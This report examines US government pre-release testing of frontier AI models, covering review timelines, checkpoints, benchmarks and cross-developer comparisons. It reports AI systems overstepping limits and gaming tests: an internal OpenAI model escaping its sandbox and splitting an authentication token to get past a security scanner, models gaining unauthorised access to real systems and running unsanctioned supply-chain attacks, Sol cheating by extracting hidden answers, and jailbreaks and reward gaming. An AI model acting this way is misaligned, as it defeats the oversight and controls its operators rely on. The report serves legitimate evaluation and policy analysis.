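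OpenAI had been previewing the model with officials for about a month before the launch, so the previews began in late May, around the time Trump postponed the order. They included meetings at the White House and may have involved demonstrations and briefings as much as hands-on testing. OpenAI accepted the limited release as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the framework and "a repeatable process for future model releases". It objected to making the arrangement permanent because that would keep the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

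During the 13-day preview, the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer the centre's questions. A source then told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light" for wide release. A White House official rejected the phrase, saying in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide the timing and scope of their releases.

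Both accounts could be accurate. The order gave the administration no formal power of approval, and OpenAI could legally have ignored the request. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. Lutnick is also in charge of export controls, so OpenAI may not have felt free to decline.

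Astra is more likely to have been reviewed under the finished framework. Lutnick interviewed Altman at a G20 technology meeting in North Carolina on 2 September, the day before the model's release. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported from the meeting that Altman called the administration's voluntary review of Astra a "productive process". OpenAI then released the model in phases, at first only to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). That first phase resembles the order's trusted-partner stage.

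Altman's remark is weak evidence of how well the review worked. He made it just before a launch, at an event where the Commerce Secretary was interviewing him, and officials have published no findings to compare it with. It is unclear how long officials had the model and whether the NSA director designated it as covered. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cyber capabilities on its own scale, which is separate from the government's threshold.

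Exactly 30 days passed between the White House briefing on 4 August and the start of Astra's release. If OpenAI gave the government the full 30 days under the new rules, access must have begun on the day the company first heard the details. More likely, either the access period was shorter or officials already had the model under an informal arrangement like the one for GPT-5.6.

### How voluntary is it?

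Critics argue, mainly from events in June, that developers cannot safely refuse to take part. According to Quartz (2026), a 12 June directive based on export controls led Anthropic to shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and gave the company about 90 minutes' notice. Two weeks later OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The Center for American Progress sees the export controls as an implicit threat to every later developer and calls the result a "de facto licensing system".

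The export-control decision apparently followed a report from Amazon that someone had bypassed the model's refusals. It did not rest on a formal test or an agreed threshold, and it had little to do with the kind of review the order describes. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary. A working framework could therefore make the government's behaviour more predictable, which is partly why OpenAI wanted one.

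Both June cases also came before the framework. They show that the administration was willing and able to press developers without it, but not what would happen to a company that refused a request under it. No such refusal is publicly known, which could mean that companies find the terms reasonable or that they fear the consequences of refusing. Davis Wright Tremaine raised a milder possibility, that officials might use the review period to extract concessions, or "soft mandates", from developers that had joined willingly.

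Some critics have the opposite complaint. The Just Security commentary that recalled Hassett's proposal argues that a government benchmark for dangerous cyber capabilities is a sound basis, but that the administration has weakened it by refusing to make the review binding. In this view, informal pressure is a poor substitute for a law because it may work only on companies that depend on good relations with Washington, and because a developer under pressure has no clear way to appeal.

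### Secret rules and competition

In its letter, the coalition mainly argues that if only the largest companies know the rules, the framework could distort the market and entrench those companies' models. Stan (2026) reported the same concern in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

A developer that knows roughly where the threshold lies could gain an advantage by predicting whether its next model will cross it, planning the launch around a possible 30-day window and preparing the secure systems that officials will want. A smaller company might discover late in development that its model needs a review it had not planned for. Semafor noted in August that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to opt in without having read the terms. The largest developers also have more chances to tell officials which terms they find workable.

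Secret rules could hide favouritism as well. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* accuses the administration of having used its regulatory power to play companies off against each other, and of having retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while excluding its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that anything of this kind has happened, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it if it did. (Adam Conner wrote both that article and the October one on open questions, so the two are not independent assessments.)

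Nobody has measured the effect on competition. It is probably small so far, because few small companies train models with the strongest cyber capabilities, and those with weaker models have nothing to submit. The effect would grow as more developers approached the threshold, because companies just below it benefit most from knowing where it is and are more likely than the market leaders to have missed the briefing.

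### The case for secrecy

The administration has offered little public argument for withholding the framework, and in September Gold expected further calls for an explanation. The strongest reasons for secrecy concern the test itself. A benchmark that measures whether a model can carry out serious cyberattacks may contain working attack methods or unrepaired flaws, and publishing it could give these to attackers. Publishing the threshold would reveal which abilities the NSA considers too advanced for current defences, and a foreign intelligence service could use it as a target for its own models.

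Secrecy also protects the test from manipulation by developers. If they knew the tasks, they could train a model on them, which would make its score misleading, or adjust a model to score just below the threshold for review.

These arguments justify hiding the tests and the exact threshold, but they are a much weaker reason to hide the procedure. The order makes this distinction by requiring a classified benchmarking process without calling for a classified framework. Even the coalition accepts in its letter that the government may have to withhold some portions for national security, but it insists that the government disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

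Attackers could use a list of trusted partners to find out which companies have early access to a powerful model, and a public calendar of reviews to find out when government systems might contain one. The White House could keep both secret and still publish how a company applies, how soon officials must answer, what qualifies a trusted partner and how a developer can contest a decision. A small developer needs all of this information to decide whether to take part, and none of it would help a foreign hacker much.

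## When in a model's life do evaluators get it, and is the time enough?

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in mid-2026, about six weeks after the first demonstrations for US officials. Its timeline shows when outside testers get access and how far into a model's life that is.

### One model's path to release

OpenAI's staff used the model first. METR (2026), which evaluated the strongest version, Sol, credited the company with monitoring internal use closely enough to catch misbehaviour. It is unclear how long this internal stage lasted.

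OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming organisations, which attack a model's safeguards, received access on 3 June, soon after officials had begun to see previews. That was 23 days before the release to partners and 36 days before the public release. METR published its findings on the day the partners got the model, and OpenAI was still testing the safeguards during the partner preview.

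Existing arrangements give the US government few ways to access models earlier. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer can consult officials during training, but the order's access period comes only just before the release to partners. According to NIST, the Commerce Department's centre had tested some models that were still unreleased in May, so some developers provide models early, or at least had models waiting for launch. But no known arrangement entitles officials to a model during training or internal use.

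### What testers do with the time

Testers first need a safe place to run the model. For a cyber test with the safeguards off, this is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that the model should not be able to leave. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, to have the model try to break out under close human supervision, and to confirm that each challenge is solvable (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The last check matters because a model given an impossible task will often look for a way round it, possibly outside the area it is allowed to touch. A government may have to repeat this work in a classified facility.

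The next job is elicitation, which means finding the tools, instructions and running time that bring out the model's full ability. This can be slow even for the developer. In one of OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra had to break into a widely used browser without expert guidance, and could split the work among up to 64 copies of itself. It produced a working attack after 29 hours. Experts then found that the test version of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release. This took another 12 hours, bringing the total running time to 41 hours, not counting the experts' work in between.

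Testers also have to repeat their trials, because a model may fail a task once and succeed the next time. In UK AISI's tests, Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.5, had done so in two of ten. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 35% to 93% for Sol and from about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5. Sol is probably the stronger model, but the intervals overlap. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many attempts. Testers can run many attempts at once if they have enough computing power and the developer allows enough queries.

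Experts then have to decide what the results mean. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. When METR discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, relying partly on OpenAI's own scores and the long-term trend.

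Finally, the findings have to reach someone who can still change the plan. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says it did not change its conclusions as a result. A government team would also have to deal with classification rules and brief several agencies. The developer then needs time to fix any flaws. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat the safeguards across many requests, in every round of its GPT-5.6 testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it heard about before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. If a tester reports such a flaw on the last day of the testing window, the developer has almost no chance to act on it.

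### What testers can prepare, and how much time they need

A government can do much of the preparation before it knows which model is coming. It can build secure facilities, clear staff, sign contracts and reserve computing power. It can also write tests and run them on older models for comparison. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex coding software for tests. OpenAI also values red teams that return for each launch, because they do not start from scratch.

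Other steps have to wait for the model, because nobody can check in advance whether it will escape a sandbox, which instructions suit it or how it will cheat. Ready-made tests can also turn out to be too easy. Sol scored 96.7% on OpenAI's internal set of hacking challenges, which leaves little room to measure a stronger successor. A team that discovers in its first week that its tests are too easy has to spend the next week writing harder ones.

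Technical faults also use up time. In UK AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. With GPT-5.5, a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying OpenAI's final safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Charnock and colleagues think that one to three weeks is usually enough only to find obvious vulnerabilities with existing tests. Testers rarely have time in that period to design new methods or re-run failed tests. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The US order's maximum of 30 calendar days contains 20 to 22 weekdays, which is roughly the European minimum.

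If setting up takes a week, and writing the report and briefing officials takes another, a 30-day window leaves 16 days for testing and a two-week window leaves none. Preparation can shorten the first week, and a good team can overlap some of the work. But Charnock and colleagues assume that staffing stays constant, so a longer window means more expert hours. This may not hold for the Commerce Department's small centre if two developers send models in the same month. Charnock and colleagues also don't measure how many dangerous abilities testers find in the fourth week compared with the first, so the 20-day figure is a reasonable convention rather than an experimental result.

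### How long testers actually had

Developers and testers rarely disclose how long an evaluation lasted. The table gives the testing windows and conditions in reports on models from 2025 and 2026. Apollo Research tests models for deception and scheming, and SecureBio is a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risk. A "railfree" version appears to lack the usual safeguards.

| Developer and model | Tester | Access before release | Version tested | Stated limits | Source |
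|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | External evaluators | 1 week | Not stated | Not stated | Charnock and colleagues |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | 1 week or less | Not stated | Apollo was concerned that the model's awareness of being tested might explain its low rate of deception | Charnock and colleagues |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | METR | 4 weeks | Not stated | Did not assess alignment or misuse | METR |
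| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | Not stated | Not stated | Could not verify the final safeguards | Digital Watch |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Four private red teams | 23 days before partners, 36 before the public | Copy of the product, with extra detail on its safeguards | Not stated | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Not stated | Final checkpoint and railfree version | Cheating prevented a robust measurement | METR |
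| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI | Not stated | Early access; checkpoint not stated | Test networks were smaller and simpler than real ones | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio | Not stated | Two pre-release checkpoints and railfree version | Not stated | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo Research | Not stated | Checkpoint not stated | The model may have noticed tests without saying so | OpenAI |
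| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Not stated | Checkpoint not stated | "Limited" testing time; tests of monitoring on agent tasks unfinished | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | US Commerce Department's centre | Not stated | "Frequently" with reduced or no safeguards | Not stated | NIST |

Only four of the ten evaluations of named models have a published length. One of those four dates from 2026, and none involves the US government. The only figure for a named government tester is for UK AISI, which had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a week or less. Charnock and colleagues give the time as "less than a week" in one place and "1 week" in another.

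These few figures may not be typical, but they show that testing windows can vary from about a week to more than a month, enough to change what a tester can attempt. For Astra, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro in early September that UK AISI had tested the model "only last week". This suggests that the institute did some of the work within days of the launch on 3 September, but it may have started much earlier. Without a start date, outsiders can't tell whether its "limited" time was days or weeks.

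Confidentiality may explain some of these gaps. METR, for instance, evaluated Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. But OpenAI published the date its private red teams started, apparently without harm, so secrecy does not seem a strong reason to withhold the date a government's evaluators started.

### The checkpoint problem

A developer can give testers more time by sending an earlier checkpoint, but the model may then change before release. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly even within 20 business days. METR avoided most of this problem with Sol because it had the final checkpoint, while SecureBio tested two earlier ones and a railfree version. OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's work gives the highest scores across these versions, so readers cannot tell how closely each score describes the model customers received.

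Testing an early checkpoint gives better evidence that the finished model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. If the checkpoint can break into a hardened server, the finished model probably can too, since further training usually adds ability. For the same reason, a checkpoint's failure is much weaker evidence that the finished model will fail.

Developers sometimes undo part of a model's training. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model had learned to game its rewards, and resumed from a checkpoint that predated this behaviour. A tester who had received the newest checkpoint during those three days would have examined a version that Anthropic then abandoned. Any worrying behaviour the tester reported might not have applied to the resumed version, and Anthropic would have had to explain why.

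Safeguards can change faster than the model. OpenAI's strongest automated jailbreak against GPT-5.6 succeeded 10% of the time in an early internal campaign but never succeeded after further fixes. A report on the safeguards from the first week could therefore have been out of date by launch. Changes can also continue after release. OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from the scores it published at launch.

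Testers can limit the problem by using an early checkpoint to set up their equipment and find the most promising lines of attack, then repeating a short set of important tests on the final version. This works only if the developer freezes the model a few days before release and clearly identifies each version. A government that receives only an early checkpoint should state in its results that it tested an earlier version than the one released.

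### Models that stay inside the company

Some models do important work without being released. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company paused access.

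In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the workplace messaging service. The model was working on a public benchmark whose rules called for participants to submit results to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together while its program ran.

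OpenAI turned these failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over longer tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions and can pause the work. It then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The company restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks. This is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders have not confirmed how well the repairs work.

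A review tied to release would have done little here. For a model with no planned release to partners, the 30-day period in Executive Order 14409 never begins. Even if OpenAI had released the model on the day it published its account, a full 30-day window would have covered only about half the time between the Erdős announcement and that day, and none of the internal use before the announcement.

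More time might not have been enough either. OpenAI says such a model's actions can unfold over days or even weeks. If one task takes two weeks, a 30-day window fits two consecutive attempts. Testers can run several copies in parallel, but they can adjust their approach only once, based on the first round. The failures also appeared during real work with real tools, which a sealed test environment reproduces poorly.

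In October 2026 OpenAI published mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Officials could tell from them that the model was very good at mathematics, but not whether it could also attack a power grid or how well OpenAI was guarding the model's weights. It is unclear whether any government had tested the model by then.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. In its GPT-5 report, METR thought developers should ideally assess such risks before or during training.

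Still, governments could not usefully test every internal model. Developers train many versions that they soon abandon, and fully evaluating them all would overwhelm a centre with $10 million a year. Reports of internal incidents would cost less. OpenAI shared some with METR during the Sol evaluation, and METR took the company's ability to detect such incidents as a reassuring sign. But METR also warned that a future model with fewer visible failures might have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, a conventional test before release cannot rule this out, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

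### When testing itself stops

Outside testing can also stop just when a government needs it. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber evaluations. An outside evaluator's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the models' instructions said it wasn't. By then Anthropic had halted cyber evaluations that could reach the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

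A separate incident at UK AISI involved an internet connection that the institute had deliberately provided. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents built on Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

Anthropic said on 31 August that external cyber evaluations of its pre-release models had resumed, and it released Mythos 5.1 the next day. Reuters reported that the pause lasted "several weeks", but Anthropic's post uses that phrase only for a pause in some of its training. Outside cyber testers probably lost much of August, when a pre-release evaluation of Mythos 5.1 would have been most useful. Anthropic has not said whether the pause applied to the US government's testers.

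The resumption came with conditions for every organisation that tests pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model's own interface. Testers must state in each prompt what the model may and may not do, and a monitor must end any run that exceeds those limits. Anthropic also recommends lengthy attempts to break the sandbox before the evaluation starts. These precautions are sensible after the events of July, but in a one-week window they could leave little time for the evaluation.

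The executive order does not provide for restoring days lost to such an interruption. If a developer gave officials a model for 30 days and testing stopped for three weeks, the officials would have nine days left unless the developer offered an extension. They would need some of that time to check that their repaired sandbox worked.

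## Can a government compare what different developers' models can do?

Even with enough time and access to every model without its safeguards, officials could struggle to say which model is the most dangerous. A score depends on the test, the software around the model, the computing budget and the scoring rules, and developers choose all of these when they publish their own results. Government testers can keep more of these constant across models. From their published results, readers can tell strong models from weak ones fairly well but cannot yet rank the strongest.

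### Developers' scores and risk levels

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. The benchmark tests a model on 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine and gives credit for each stage it reaches toward a working exploit. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores of 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview and 40.7% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark.

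These three numbers are not directly comparable, because CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in its own software and stopped each model after 300 messages per task, while OpenAI may have used a different set-up. The vulnerabilities were also public, so a newer model's training data could have included the answers. OpenAI shared this concern and built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that set too, which is good evidence that it is the stronger of OpenAI's two models. But the set is internal to OpenAI, so outsiders cannot use it to compare Astra with a model from Anthropic or Google.

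Developers' risk levels are even harder to compare. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical", the level above "High" on the cyber scale in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Roughly, Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. An official can't tell from these ratings which model is better at hacking or which would be more useful to a weapons programme.

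Two companies with identical scales could also rate the same model differently, because a rating partly reflects how cautious the company is. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not "rule out" critical capabilities in Astra. A company that waited for positive proof would have assigned the critical level later or never.

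Outsiders can apply a company's scale themselves but may still depend on the company's data. METR relied partly on OpenAI's scores when it concluded that Sol did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, a separate category in the framework.

### One simulated network, several models

UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack, "The Last Ones", comes closer to a like-for-like test. The model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 machines and must progress from reconnaissance to full control. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

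In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had finished the attack in three of ten attempts. No model had finished it before. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The table adds results from later reports for other models, including two Chinese ones.

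| Model | Attempts that finished the attack | Average progress, out of 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 in the first report, 3 of 10 in May | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 | Not stated |
| GLM-5.2 | Not stated | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

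The newer Mythos Preview finished six attempts and GPT-5.5 finished three, but chance could easily produce such a gap, as Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, shows. Together the two models finished 9 of 20 attempts. If they were equally able, all 167,960 ways of distributing the nine successes among the 20 attempts would be equally likely. In 62,120 of them, one model or the other gets at least six successes, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.37. Two equally good models would therefore show a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference real.

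The test's ten attempts per model are too few to rank the models or to show that they are equal. If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, testers would need a little over 40 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that could require more than four billion tokens for each model.

The improvement between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints, from three to six, has the same p-value of 0.37. But UK AISI had other evidence of improvement, because the newer checkpoint also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that later versions of one model can change its estimate of what frontier models can do. Whether testers find Anthropic ahead of OpenAI can therefore depend on which version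 of each model they had.

When a model has only a few attempts, its average progress is more informative than a count of complete successes, because a model that fails at step 31 gets credit for the first 30. But the steps come in sequence, so a model can get stuck at one step before it reaches later ones it could have done. When the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower, AISI noted that it had got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure was little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

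More attempts would not make the simulated network more realistic. It has no active defenders, and the test does not penalize a model for setting off alarms. A stealthy model and a clumsy one could therefore earn the same score, although a real security team would catch the clumsy one much sooner.

Other tests rank Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in a different order. CAISI measured 70.5% for GPT-5.5 and 65.6% for Mythos Preview on its set of 285 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. The standard errors are nearly three points each, so this is close to a tie. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview led by 16.5 points with standard errors of about one point, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

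The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* summarised UK AISI's first GPT-5.5 results as rough parity, which was reasonable for the tasks tested. Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the institute's expert-level challenges and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. In April, UK AISI had reported 73% for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks, perhaps on a slightly different set. But a defence planner who read only the headline would miss CAISI's ExploitBench results, which suggest that Mythos Preview was considerably better at building browser exploits.

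The best models are also becoming too capable for the tests to measure. UK AISI measures time horizons for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate, whereas METR uses 50%. Only six of UK AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Without that limit, the models succeed too often for UK AISI to calculate a time horizon.

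The cap keeps the measurement usable but understates what the models can do, and may understate some models more than others. UK AISI found in its network simulations that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets. Testing an old and a new model on the same small budget can therefore understate the gap between them for an attacker who can spend more.

### The harness and the marking

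The software around a model, called its harness, can greatly affect its score on a test. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. It measures how a model explores and learns, and has no direct bearing on cyberattacks. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's software.

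The two harnesses differ mainly in how much earlier work is available to the model. With the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes down. The adapted harness also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapted harness and the reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points above its best result with the standard harness. The best run with the adapted harness also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the standard one.

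OpenAI had already complained about this effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two memory features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and argues that evaluators should use the settings customers use. ARC Prize keeps the plain harness to test every company's model the same way, but now publishes both results.

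Each harness suits a different purpose. An official who wants to know how much damage a model could do should use the best available harness, because a capable attacker would. For ranking models, a shared harness is safer, since otherwise the scores also reflect how much effort each company put into its own software. Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9%, from a different harness, against Sol's 7.8% with the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the technology site was among the outlets that made this mistake. Astra scored about eight times as much as Sol when both used the standard harness, but the mixed comparison makes it nearly 13 times.

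Scoring rules can have an even larger effect. METR's tests of Sol gave a time horizon of 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that the lowest figure would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest would put it far ahead of both.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring whether a model can complete tasks without cheating. But a model that extracts hidden source code to find an answer shows some skill at intrusion, which a security agency might want to count. Even the 11.3-hour figure has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators using the same scoring rule could still get different results.

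UK AISI says its staff manually review transcripts for all its published capability evaluations to make sure that cheating has not inflated the scores. This takes expert time, and a small centre may not be able to do it for every developer's model.

### Astra and Sol outside their instructions

Comparisons of behaviour have the same problem as comparisons of skill. On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder compromises software or a supplier that the real targets rely on. Nobody had asked the models to attack, and the targets were outside the task's scope. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed such an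 attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%.

OpenAI had published the opposite ranking when it launched Astra. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also states in Astra's system card that its alignment evaluations show Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

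Both results may be correct. The scenarios differ, and OpenAI could have made Astra safer in situations that resemble the Hugging Face incident without changing its behaviour in others. Differences in ability may also explain part of UK AISI's finding. To complete a supply-chain attack, a model must both attempt to go out of bounds and have the skill to succeed, so a stronger model could complete attacks more often even if it attempted them no more often. Testers could check this by counting attempts separately from successes.

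A government with only OpenAI's figures would have believed that Astra behaved better than the other model in every setting. The British institute had access to both models and could write its own scenarios, so it was able to find a setting where Astra behaved worse.

### Chinese models

American and British testers get Chinese models only when the public does, and they have to decide how much to trust the developers' own scores.

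CAISI began publishing such evaluations in September 2025, when it found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The gap between Kimi and GPT-5 varied greatly by subject. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%, but on one set of mathematics problems Kimi scored 93.1% and GPT-5 scored 91.8%.

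In its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the US frontier overall. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months, because the model roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen.

CAISI calculated its estimate with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

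DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points on this scale, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, the method would predict that V4 Pro succeeds about 7% of the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI compared V4 Pro with older US models and found that it performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

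A single ability score depends on which subjects go into it and how much weight each gets. CAISI gave equal weight to five: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 on two of the three mathematics sets and matched it on the third. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. More weight on mathematics would have narrowed the overall gap. The gap also varied by subject in CAISI's July assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. That model performed like a US model six months older overall, but like one only four months older on cyber tasks.

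CAISI took several steps to counter suspicion that it had picked tests to suit American companies. It committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to confirm that it was running the model properly. For GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics problems; scores were 5–10% lower without it. It also ran both companies' models on its own servers, where nobody could change them during the test.

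The remaining weakness is that outsiders cannot check PortBench, because its tasks are kept secret to prevent developers from training on them. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in prompts, harness and budget. These differences matter less when comparing models within CAISI's table than when comparing its scores with a developer's.

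CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and its tasks include promoting American AI abroad, which gives critics another reason for suspicion. But not all of its findings have favoured American companies. It found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest US equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

A former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy criticised the delays in an article for Just Security, calling US testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic". According to the article, CAISI had tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the department for months while its leaders hesitated. A comparison is of little use for planning if it arrives after the next model is out.

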